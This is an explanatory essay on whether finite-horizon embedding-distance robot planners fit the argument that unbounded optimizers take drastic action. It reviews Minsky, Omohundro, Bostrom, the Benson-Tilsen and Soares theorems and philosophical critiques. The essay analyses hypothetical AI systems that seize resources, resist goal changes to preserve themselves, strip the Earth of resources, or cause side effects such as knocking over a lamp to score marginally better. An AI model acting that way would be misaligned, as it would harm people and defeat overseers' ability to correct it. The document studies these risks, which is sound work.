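# Whether finite-horizon embedding-distance planners fit the argument that unbounded maximizers take drastic action

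## How a planner steers toward a goal embedding

Some robots are given a goal as a photograph of how the scene should look when the job is done, such as a cup standing on a plate. A neural network turns the photograph and the robot's current camera view into lists of numbers, called embeddings. A second network predicts how the camera view's embedding would change under different movements. The robot's controller picks the short sequence of actions whose predicted embedding is closest to the photograph's, carries out part of the sequence, then takes a new picture and searches again. This kind of controller can be called an embedding-distance planner.

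Research groups built most of these planners in 2025 and 2026, for robot arms on tabletops and for small simulated worlds. They bear on AI safety because of an older argument that any capable optimizer given an objective it can never fully attain will gather resources, resist interruption and turn to extreme measures, since any of these might bring it a little closer. An embedding-distance planner is an optimizer in the mathematical sense, and anyone can give it a goal photograph that no movement of the arm can reproduce. Whether the argument applies to it depends on mechanical details such as how far ahead it plans, how often it replans, which movements it can choose from and how well it predicts their effects.

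### From pictures to predictions

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector, called the image's embedding. If the encoder maps two scenes to nearly the same vector, the planner treats them as nearly identical, even if they look different to a person.

V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot planner introduced in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), is a good worked example. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design in which a network predicts embeddings instead of pixels, and AC stands for action-conditioned. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict their embeddings from the visible patches. The trained encoder represents a single frame as a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, about 360,000 numbers in all. Much smaller embeddings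 can also work. The planner in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) represents a frame with 192 numbers.

An encoder describes only what the camera sees now. To choose between movements, the planner also needs an action-conditioned world model, a network that takes the current embedding and an action and predicts the next embedding. Assran and colleagues froze their encoder and trained a world model of about 300 million parameters on top of it, using less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people steering a Franka robot arm by remote control. Each frame came with seven numbers describing the state of the arm's hand: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The action was the change in those numbers between one frame and the next, a quarter of a second later. Training penalized the difference between the predicted embedding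 and the embedding of the frame that followed, with a second penalty for predictions two steps long.

Assran and colleagues trained the world model on both failed and successful attempts, and gave it no information about the task, any reward, or whether an attempt succeeded. The model therefore learned how the view changes when the hand moves, but not which changes are desirable. That information comes only from the goal photograph, which is provided when the model is used.

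### The cost

Write $z_g$ for the embedding of the goal photograph and $\hat z_{t+H}$ for the embedding that the world model predicts after a sequence of $H$ actions starting at time $t$. The cost of the sequence is the distance between the two:

$$C(a_1,\dots,a_H)=\lVert \hat z_{t+H}-z_g\rVert$$

$H$ is the planning horizon. V-JEPA 2-AC measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings. If embeddings had only two numbers and the goal were (4, 1), a plan ending at (1, 1) would be at distance 3 and a plan ending at (3, 2) would be at distance 2, so the planner would prefer the second plan. LeWorldModel adds up squared differences instead, so one large mismatch adds more to the distance than several small ones with the same total.

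The formula scores only the predicted end of the plan. It does not penalize the route or the effort, and changes to objects along the way matter only if they show in the final embedding. Anything that would happen after step $H$ has no effect on the score.

Such a cost can guide a robot only if it falls when the robot makes the right movement. Assran and colleagues checked this for one reaching task by computing the cost over a range of sideways and forward movements. Matching the goal photograph required a movement of 10 centimetres along one axis. The cost was lowest at about 5 centimetres along that axis, which is the right direction but about half the distance. A planner can tolerate this error if it observes the scene again after every step.

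### One control cycle

With the pieces in place, a single cycle of V-JEPA 2-AC runs as follows.

1. The camera takes a picture, and the encoder turns it into the current embedding. The goal photograph has gone through the same encoder, and its embedding stays fixed.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on no movement, under a cap of about 13 centimetres on each movement.
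3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the next embedding. If the horizon is longer than one step, it takes its own prediction as the new starting point and repeats this until it has covered all $H$ actions.
4. The planner computes each candidate's distance to the goal embedding and keeps the few candidates with the lowest cost, the "elites".
5. It shifts the centre of the distribution to the average of the elites, sets its width to their spread, and draws a fresh batch. After ten rounds the centre of the distribution is the plan.
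6. The robot carries out the first $K$ actions of the plan. $K$ is the execution length, and in V-JEPA 2-AC it equals one.
7. The camera takes a new picture, and the cycle begins again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, a general search technique from the 1990s based on repeated sampling. The whole cycle is model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short sequence, executes its first part, observes the result and plans again. Engineers used MPC in industrial plants decades before anyone combined it with a neural network.

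The search is approximate. Maes and colleagues note that the cross-entropy method is not guaranteed to find the best plan when the cost has several local minima, and that it struggles as the number of action dimensions grows. The planner settles on the best region that its random sampling happened to find, unlike an idealized optimizer that examines every strategy open to it.

Sampling is also slow. V-JEPA 2-AC predicted the outcomes of 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 predictions for each movement of the arm, which took 16 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. This was with a horizon of one, meaning the planner compared single movements by their predicted effect on the scene one step later.

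### What V-JEPA 2-AC achieved on real arms

Assran and colleagues ran the planner on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid recordings, with one uncalibrated camera and no further training on site, though they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They compared the planner with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations, which they had trained further on the full Droid collection. The figures below are averages across the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

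| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Reaching suits a one-step planner because every good movement makes the camera view a little more like the goal photograph. In the three reaching runs that Assran and colleagues plotted, the distance between hand and target shrank at every step and ended below 4 centimetres. Grasping is harder because the fingers have to straddle the object with little room for error. Oddly, the planner succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test. Each success rate comes from twenty trials, too few to support much on its own.

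In the pick-and-place tests, the experimenters gave the planner two photographs in addition to the one of the finished job. One showed the object in the gripper, and the other showed it near its destination. The planner pursued the image of the grasp for 4 steps, the image of the object near its destination for 10, and the final image for the last 4. It switched images after these fixed numbers of steps, whether or not the arm had achieved the subgoal. This matters for the safety argument because the experimenters, not the planner, worked out that the arm had to grasp the object before moving it.

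Assran and colleagues acknowledge that pick-and-place without such images requires planning over a long horizon, which they say is difficult for two reasons. Prediction errors accumulate when the world model uses its own predictions as input, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

### The planners of 2026

Most later planners kept this cycle but changed its parts. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, trains a small encoder and world model together, with about 15 million parameters in total, and finishes a search in under a second. It groups actions into blocks of five and plans five blocks ahead, so its horizon is 25 steps of the simulated environment. It executes the entire plan before observing again, so $K$ equals $H$. This makes it much less reactive than V-JEPA 2-AC, even though it plans further ahead.

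*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is the direct successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, with world models of up to 8 billion parameters. On a real Franka arm, it plans five steps ahead, executes two, and starts the next search from the rest of the old plan. It receives one photograph of the final state and no subgoals. Over 30 episodes per task, the largest model grasped the object in 67%, held it in the air to the end in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. V-JEPA 2-AC, which also received photographs of subgoals, completed pick-and-place in 65 to 80%. The protocols differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that the human-supplied subgoals accounted for much of V-JEPA 2-AC's success. Using a larger model did not obviously help with pick-and-place, since the 2-billion-parameter version reached 31%.

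Many papers have built on LeWorldModel within the year. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) changes how the world model learns but keeps the same search and replanning. *LaLa-World* (2026) runs the same loop, with the same squared distance, on six simulated datasets and one real one. Others replace the random sampling. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) refines the actions with a gradient-based solver and adds a second cost term that compares a decoded description of the predicted end state with that of the goal. *LeFlow* (2026) generates whole paths through embedding space in one pass, then checks them with the world model. Its horizon is still fixed and short. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) draws candidates from a learned distribution of plausible actions and improves them by gradient descent. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*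 (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) keeps LeWorldModel's networks and sampling but aims each plan at a recorded frame a short way along the route.

| Planner | Described by | Horizon $H$ | Executed before replanning, $K$ | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Assran and colleagues | 1 step | 1 step | 800 samples, 10 rounds |
| LeWorldModel | Maes and colleagues | 25 steps | 25 steps | 300 samples, 10 or 30 rounds |
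| RoboJEPA | Zholus and colleagues | 5 steps | 2 steps | 4,096 samples, 10 to 15 rounds |
| LeWAM | Fu and colleagues | 25 steps in most tests | 5 steps | learned proposals, gradient descent |
| Graph Anchors | Sakib and colleagues | 50 steps in mazes, 10 when pushing objects | 25 steps in mazes, up to 10 when pushing | 300 samples, 30 rounds |

Step counts are not exactly comparable between systems, because a step is a quarter of a second in V-JEPA 2-AC's training video and a fifth of a second in RoboJEPA's. Measured at the pace of the recordings, the planner on either robot predicts at most about a second ahead to score its options.

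### Three ways for a goal to be unreachable

People say a planner "cannot reach" its goal in very different situations, and the safety argument concerns only one of them.

A goal may be farther away than the planner's horizon. If LeWorldModel plans 25 steps at a time in a maze and the goal is 200 steps away, none of its plans can reach the goal, so it picks the one that ends closest in embedding distance. That plan sometimes makes progress toward the goal, but not always. Sakib and colleagues found that LeWorldModel solved half of the maze problems with goals 50 steps away, twice its horizon, but only 13% of those with goals 200 steps away. Better prediction would not necessarily solve this problem. When Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a five-step planner an exact simulator in place of its world model, its success rate still fell from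 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty.

An attainable goal can look impossible when a planner misses a step needed to reach it. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu et al., 2026) shows a robot arm pulling at a drawer that a cup is blocking. The arm's planner has set a target that its lower level cannot reach, so the pulling fails. The paper's own planner moves the cup aside first and then opens the drawer.

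A goal may also lie beyond the episode's step budget. Experimenters stop a trial after a fixed number of steps: 20 for RoboJEPA on the real arm, 50 for LeWorldModel in several of its simulated tasks, and 100 for the robot-arm tests in *Slot-JEPA* (2026). V-JEPA 2-AC's schedule for moving one object took 18 steps. At that pace, an arm could not reach a goal photograph in which two objects have swapped places within a 20-step episode, although it could with more steps. The budget does not appear in the cost, and a basic planner chooses its last action by the same rule as its first.

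Finally, a goal may be infeasible, which here means only that no available sequence of actions, however long, produces the scene in the photograph. For example, the photograph may show a blue cup when the room contains only a red one. Or it may show the gripper turned by ninety degrees when the planner is RoboJEPA's, which holds the gripper's orientation fixed and searches only over position and grip. A goal can also become infeasible partway through an episode. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes a shortcut over ice, falls through, and loses the rest of the episode.

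Published success rates provide very little evidence about infeasible goals, because experimenters deliberately avoid them. Maes and colleagues pick the start and the goal from the same recorded trajectory so that a route between them exists. Zholus and colleagues photograph the robot itself in the goal state, after running a set motion and putting the object in the gripper by hand. When an episode in these studies fails, the likely causes are a distant goal, a short budget or a poor prediction.

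The planner cannot distinguish the cases because no step of the cycle tests whether the goal is attainable. The search returns the candidate with the lowest cost, the arm moves, and the next search begins, whether the goal is two steps away or does not exist.

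## The argument that an optimizer with an unattainable goal takes drastic action

Some AI researchers have worried for decades about searches that return their best candidate whether or not the goal can be reached. Their argument concerns machines that reason far better than people, not robot arms, and it began with a problem in mathematics.

### Minsky's theorem-prover

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) retells the example from a standard textbook, with a machine that might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the machine turns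 all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The entry credits Minsky with the idea only tentatively.

The machine in this story has one aim, and more computing improves its chances of achieving it. It therefore has a reason to turn the Earth's matter into computers, even though it is not malicious. At the time, nobody knew whether a proof existed. If none did, the machine would never have had a reason to stop unless it discovered this.

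On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

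This shows that Minsky's goal was attainable without a planet's worth of hardware. It does not test his reasoning, because his machine chooses for itself among all possible ways of getting a proof, including seizing more computers, but Alpöge says he steered the work himself. According to the summary of his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the problem and then moved to a setting in which he thought two ideas could be combined. Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end. Minsky's example can also be restated with another conjecture, ideally one that has no proof.

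Some people still took the news as a bad sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that this was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to carry over to anything that one can definitely test, including improving AI itself. That is a reason to think future machines will be good at finding plans, but it doesn't settle whether they would choose plans like the one in Minsky's story.

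### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and amass resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it predicts that its own destruction would mean fewer paperclips, it has a reason to stay in working order. It also has a reason to resist a change of goals, since a version of itself with other goals would make fewer paperclips.

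Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill out a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. Bostrom thinks an AI system would likewise value survival or resources as a means to its other goals.

Bostrom calls the idea instrumental convergence: a few means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He attaches conditions that people often leave out. His argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. More intelligent agents are more likely to recognize useful means, and he mostly has a superintelligence in mind. He adds that agents without the technology to gather resources easily may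 often find that doing so is not worth the effort.

Giving a machine a modest goal may not stop it from acquiring more and more resources. Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. The agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that it weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability. After making the paperclips, it still cannot be certain that there are 32 and that all meet the specification. Suppose the first count leaves a 1% chance of a mistake, and each further inspection removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The probability of success rises from 99% to 99.9%, then to 99.99%. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but none is zero. As long as inspections use up nothing the agent values and no other action has a higher expected utility, it will keep inspecting and acquiring resources to inspect with.

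The footnote extends the argument to attainable goals, such as making 32 paperclips. The agent can make 32 paperclips but can never be completely certain that it has, so certainty becomes an unattainable goal. This applies only to an agent that scores probabilities, not to a planner that scores a single predicted embedding.

Discounting the future does not necessarily restrain such an agent either. Bostrom considers one that discounts future resources exponentially and can expand no faster than light. He argues that launching a probe a hundred million years from now would still be worthwhile, because the resources used for the launch are discounted by the same factor as the benefit. A fixed planning horizon works differently. If the planner uses resources within the horizon but the benefit arrives after it, the planner counts those resources in full and ignores the benefit.

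### A formal model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, put the argument into mathematical form. Their model universe has $n$ regions. At each time step $t$, region $i$ is in some state $s_i$, and the agent chooses an action for every region. The agent also divides a set of resources $R^t$ among the regions. The share $R_i^t$ given to region $i$ determines the set of actions $A_i(R_i^t)$ the agent can take there. Actions can use up, preserve or produce resources.

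"Resources" here include energy and matter, but also machines that convert one material into another and spacecraft that let the agent act in regions it could not affect before. They matter to the agent only because they enlarge the set of things it can do.

A strategy is a finite sequence of actions $\langle \bar a^0,\dots,\bar a^k\rangle$, together with a division of resources at each step. It is feasible if the agent has the resources it needs at every step, and it ends with a special action, HALT. The agent's utility is a sum over regions, and only the final state $\bar s^k$ counts. The agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest utility:

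$$U(\bar s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(s_i),\qquad \text{chosen strategy}=\underset{\langle \bar a^k\rangle\,\in\,\text{Feasible}}{\arg\max}\;U(\bar s^{\,k})$$

The agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ has the same value in every state of that region. The agent then acts there only to serve its goals in other regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a course of action in one region that returns all the resources it borrows and at some point yields extra. Their informal example is making solar panels, which takes energy at first and returns it later. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

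They prove three theorems about an agent and a region with a cheap lunch in it.

- If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch uses only resources that some optimal strategy leaves idle, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the extra resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
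- If the agent does care about the region, every optimal strategy still extracts resources from it, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference that the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

Each proof is only a few lines long, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's claim obvious. The model is valuable because it makes the assumptions explicit.

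The toy example is a universe of bits divided into regions of equal size. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means permanently disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. People live in the first, which has weight zero. The second has weight one and starts as four 0s. If the agent leaves the first region alone, it has to burn two bits of the second to flip the other two, ending with a utility of 2. If it burns all four bits of the first region, it can flip every bit of the second, ending with a utility of 4. Burning the first bit gains the agent nothing until a step later, when it uses the energy.

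Giving the people's region a positive weight changes what the agent does there, but the agent still interferes. It sets bits in that region to 1 and burns others for energy, leaving at most one 0. With or without the positive weight, the inhabitants lose any other arrangement they preferred.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the real Earth would be worth stripping in this sense. They cite estimates that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight per day, and that the plant and animal matter on an average square metre stores another 100 million joules of chemical energy. They don't think the far greater supply of energy in space would spare the Earth, because an agent that can profit from both sources has no reason to pass up either.

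The agent in this model, like an embedding-distance planner, scores only the final state of a plan with finitely many steps. A finite horizon is therefore not enough to exempt such a planner from the argument.

Engineers fix a planner's horizon in advance, at between one and fifty steps in the systems of 2025 and 2026, whereas the agent in the model can choose a strategy of any finite length. If an energy source takes a thousand steps to return the energy spent on it, the agent still considers strategies long enough to gain from it. The agent knows exactly what each action will do and always finds the best strategy. The theorems also assume that some available action yields a surplus of resources. For a robot arm, one can check whether this is true.

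Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge most of this. They write that their model is not suited to determining when a limited agent would start to behave this way, but they claim that if a perfect maximizer would strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximate one very likely would too, if it could figure out how. Self-preservation fits the model awkwardly because the agent is not part of the universe being modeled. They suggest representing the agent's death as a state of some region after which none of the agent's actions has any effect.

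### Four senses of "unbounded"

People often call the agent in these arguments unbounded, which can refer to at least four things: its objective (no result is ever good enough), its time horizon (it considers consequences however distant), its options (it can do anything physically possible), or its search (it always finds the best plan available). The agents discussed so far differ on these points.

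| | Bostrom's 32-paperclip agent | Benson-Tilsen and Soares' agent | Embedding-distance planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Success has a fixed value, but certainty of success is out of reach | Has a maximum, since the number of states is finite | Distance cannot fall below zero, and stays above it if the goal is infeasible |
| Time | No limit | Finite, but of any length | $H$ steps |
| Options | Anything it can do at no relevant cost | Every feasible strategy, including those that produce resources | Movements of one arm, or moves in a simulated world |
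| Search | Finds the best action | Finds the best strategy | Samples or refines a limited number of candidates |

None of the three needs an objective with no maximum. The one that strips regions of their resources has a utility with a maximum, which it might reach. An objective that the agent can never fully satisfy gives it a motive to continue, but what it does next depends on its time, options and search. An unbounded maximizer, the idealized agent of the classic argument, searches all feasible strategies over an unlimited future for the one that best serves its objective. It is unbounded in its time, options and search, whatever its objective.

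### Six premises

Drastic action means acquiring resources, resisting interruption or making large, irreversible changes because doing so serves the agent's objective. Concluding that a particular optimizer will take such action requires six premises.

1. **The objective still rewards further effort.** A better score is still available, even if the best conceivable score is not. For Minsky's machine, the score is the probability of finding a proof.
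2. **The agent is indifferent to what it disturbs.** By the third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, it is enough that the agent cares less about the disturbance than it stands to gain.
3. **Payoffs arrive within its foresight.** Supercomputers take years to build, and only an agent that counts what happens afterwards has a reason to start.
4. **Its actions can obtain resources.** This includes indirect routes, such as persuading or paying people.
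5. **It can predict that they help.** The agent has to connect the resource with the objective before it acts.
6. **Its search finds the plan.** A good plan that the agent never considers has no influence on what it does.

An unattainable goal bears only on premise 1. It doesn't give an agent longer foresight, more options or better predictions. Bostrom and Minsky could assume premises 3 to 6 because they were writing about machines with superhuman abilities, for which these premises are nearly true by definition. Whether each premise holds for an existing machine is an empirical question, and some may hold while others don't.

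A machine that does not satisfy premise 5 may still do a great deal of damage, but through ignorance rather than as a means to its goal.

### Three objections from philosophers

The philosophers who have examined instrumental convergence most closely mostly accept that resources are useful. They doubt that much follows about behaviour.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow points out that a thing can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time more than the money and might well fail. He also considers an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for the system to stop to hoard resources or develop new technology, because that would delay the delivery.

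Gallow then asks what one could predict about a superintelligent agent without knowing anything about its desires. He draws the desires at random, treating all possible outcomes alike. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if only one of them gathers resources. He finds that such agents are biased only toward leaving less to chance, preserving their own desires, and making choices that allow more choices later.

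The bias against chance is statistical. An act with one certain outcome is worth as much as the agent values that outcome, which could be a lot or very little. An act with four equally likely outcomes is worth the average of four random values, and averages vary less. The best of several acts is therefore more likely to be one whose value varies widely. This bias does not favour survival or wealth. Gallow remarks that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may well leave more to chance than ending its existence.

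Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a partial answer. He treats a position as more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position extends that range in every direction relative to another, any expected-utility maximizer that is not indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the more powerful position. It will also accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. Gallow is right that pursuing power has downsides, but they only limit how much an agent will give up for it.

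Gallow's argument has a more direct answer when a machine's objective is known. Gallow draws desires at random because he grants Bostrom that a superintelligence could want anything. He also allows for an agent that cares about its own actions, such as one that would rather not take time away from calculating the digits of pi. But an embedding-distance planner's objective is fixed by a formula and a photograph, and the basic formula gives no weight to how the planner reaches the goal. The milk example then depends on whether the preparation helps soon enough, which is premise 3. Gallow's argument is strong against confident forecasts about unknown minds, but much weaker against a conditional claim about a particular optimizer.

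Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together.

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

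Only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit supports the conclusion people worry about, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments are far from establishing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. To be catastrophic, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else. He doubts that developers will build such agents. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds, though one answer in a chat is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the power to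 act.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, applies the same doubts to formal results, including the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that keep their options open. He finds the bit universe result unsurprising, because agents who care nothing for humanity will not treat it well. He thinks such models also need an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. The designers set the weights, so they could also give the human region a large one.

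That last suggestion is risky because an agent that gives a region a large weight rearranges it to suit its own utility function, as the bit universe shows. This helps the inhabitants only if the designers scored the right things. The objection about the wise fool is stronger, but embedding-distance planners really are as simple as the agent Thorstad finds implausible. A basic planner judges a plan only by the distance between two vectors, so it has no regard for fairness or the law that could hold it back. Premise 2 is therefore easier to defend for such a planner than for a language model. However, premises 3 to 6 require a good deal of wisdom, which the planner lacks.

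Thorstad's point about degree still holds, because evidence that a planner can take one preparatory step is not evidence that it will take a thousand. The planner in He et al. moved a cup out of the way before opening a drawer, which is a useful intermediate step of the kind the thesis predicts. The step was harmless and ended as soon as the drawer was free. To conclude that a machine would consume the Earth, one has to show that the benefit of the next resource also outweighs the effort of getting it within the agent's foresight, that the agent can obtain the resource and predict its use, and that the same is true of every resource after that.

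Tarsney's own objection is that power often fails to rank an agent's options. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between the ability to rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, and the ability to make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid only one outcome should rule it out, because boosting another would leave a 1 in 12 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome should boost it, for a 1 in 4 chance of getting it instead of 1 in 9. Without knowing what the agent wants, nobody can say which ability gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice. Tarsney proves that no measure of power, or of any other convergent goal, can avoid such gaps.

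Tarsney thinks the gaps matter least when an agent could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Whatever the agent wanted, that position would be better than almost any other it could occupy. If future AI systems have a good chance of gaining that kind of power, most of them will find it tempting, unless they can already expect very good results without it or the attempt would require sacrificing too much. If they live in a world of many competing powers, as people do now, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

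The gaps are not a problem for an embedding-distance planner, since the distance formula can compare any two predicted outcomes. But V-JEPA 2-AC chooses among arm movements of at most about 13 centimetres, and none of them comes close to giving it near-absolute power.

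## What minimizing distance does when the goal cannot be reached

Suppose a robot arm can reach 80 cm from its base, and someone gives it a goal photograph showing its gripper at a point 100 cm from the base, perhaps because they moved the base back after taking the picture. For simplicity, assume the embedding distance equals the distance in centimetres between the gripper and that point.

The gripper starts 50 cm from the base and 50 cm from the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC caps each movement at about 13 cm, so the planner moves the gripper out to 63 cm, then 76, then 80, and the distance to the goal falls to 37, 24 and 20 cm. No further movement lowers it, so the arm stops there, apart from small twitches due to the random sampling.

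Those 20 cm are the residual distance, the smallest distance to an infeasible goal that the planner can achieve. If $\mathcal R$ is the set of embeddings of every scene that some available sequence of actions can produce, the residual distance is

$$d^*=\min_{z\in\mathcal R}\lVert z-z_g\rVert$$

When the goal cannot be reached, the smallest distance the planner can achieve is usually above zero. The exception is when the encoder maps some attainable scene to the same vector as the goal photograph, in which case the planner treats the goal as reached.

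The argument for drastic action assumes that the objective still rewards further effort. For this arm, that is true until the gripper reaches 80 cm, and after that only if some other kind of action can lower the distance.

The planner can reduce the distance by at most 30 cm, but this does not limit how drastic its actions can be. As *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out, the search ranks candidates by the distance alone. Suppose a violent jerk of the arm would slide the base forward by a millimetre and knock a lamp off a shelf behind the camera. The jerk brings the distance to 19.9 cm and staying still leaves it at 20 cm, so the planner chooses the jerk. A millimetre is enough because knocking the lamp down does not add to the distance. The residual distance was therefore 19.9 cm all along, since it depends on every available action, including those the designers never thought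 of.

A designer can penalize effort by adding a second term to the objective. If the penalty for the jerk is equivalent to 1 cm of distance, the planner will no longer select it to get a millimetre closer. Control engineers do this routinely, but a penalty on motor effort would not protect the lamp from a gentle movement.

### Getting closer and getting there

The arm could instead have an objective worth 1 if the gripper ends within a centimetre of its place in the photograph and 0 otherwise. An agent that is certain it cannot get there expects 0 from every plan, so it is indifferent between stretching out to 80 cm, folding itself up and knocking over the lamp. The objective neither favours nor discourages drastic action, and what the agent does depends on how its program breaks ties.

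This only works if the agent is certain that the goal is impossible. If it gives one plan a one-in-a-million chance of success and another two in a million, it prefers the second, whatever the side effects. Minsky's machine and Bostrom's 32-paperclip agent keep going for the same reason. Proof that the goal was impossible would remove their reason to continue, but a planner that minimizes distance would still proceed to the residual distance and stop there, just as it would without the proof.

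*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* describes what happens when an agent that may fall through ice plans from a single prediction, without probabilities. A world model trained with squared error predicts the average of the possible futures, so the fall never appears in the prediction. After the fall, the distance still measures how close the agent is to the goal, not whether it can get there. The paper replaces the distance with an estimate of the time needed to reach the goal, so a position from which the agent cannot recover no longer counts as close.

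*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) combines the distance with a learned estimate of what the agent can reach within a given number of steps. Plans score well if they end near the goal and look attainable. Such changes help when only some routes are dead ends. If the goal was infeasible from the start, an accurate estimate would be low for every route to it, and the planner would need another way to rank its plans. If it ranks them by distance, it behaves like the basic planner.

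### What control theory has proved

Control engineers call the value a controller aims for a setpoint, and they have studied unreachable setpoints for decades. A setpoint may be unreachable because it is beyond what a pump or heater can deliver, or because it is incompatible with another setpoint. Engineers usually ask whether the system settles at the best steady state, meaning the best condition it can hold indefinitely with constant inputs.

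Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008), in *MPC for tracking piecewise constant references for constrained linear systems*, designed a controller that picks its own stand-in target. At each step it chooses a sequence of $N$ inputs $u(i)$ together with a steady state $x_s$ that it is able to hold, with matching input $u_s$. It minimizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\Big(\lVert x(i)-x_s\rVert_Q^2+\lVert u(i)-u_s\rVert_R^2\Big)+\lVert x(N)-x_s\rVert_P^2+\lVert x_s-\hat x_s\rVert_T^2$$

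where $x(i)$ is the predicted state and $\hat x_s$ is the target that the operator asked for. The sum and the term after it pull the system toward the stand-in, and the last term pulls the stand-in toward the real target. $Q$, $R$, $P$ and $T$ are weights. In their example, the output can settle anywhere between −4.95 and 4.95. When the operator asks for −5.5, the system goes to −4.95 and stays there, with a residual distance of 0.55. When the operator then asks for 2, it goes to 2.

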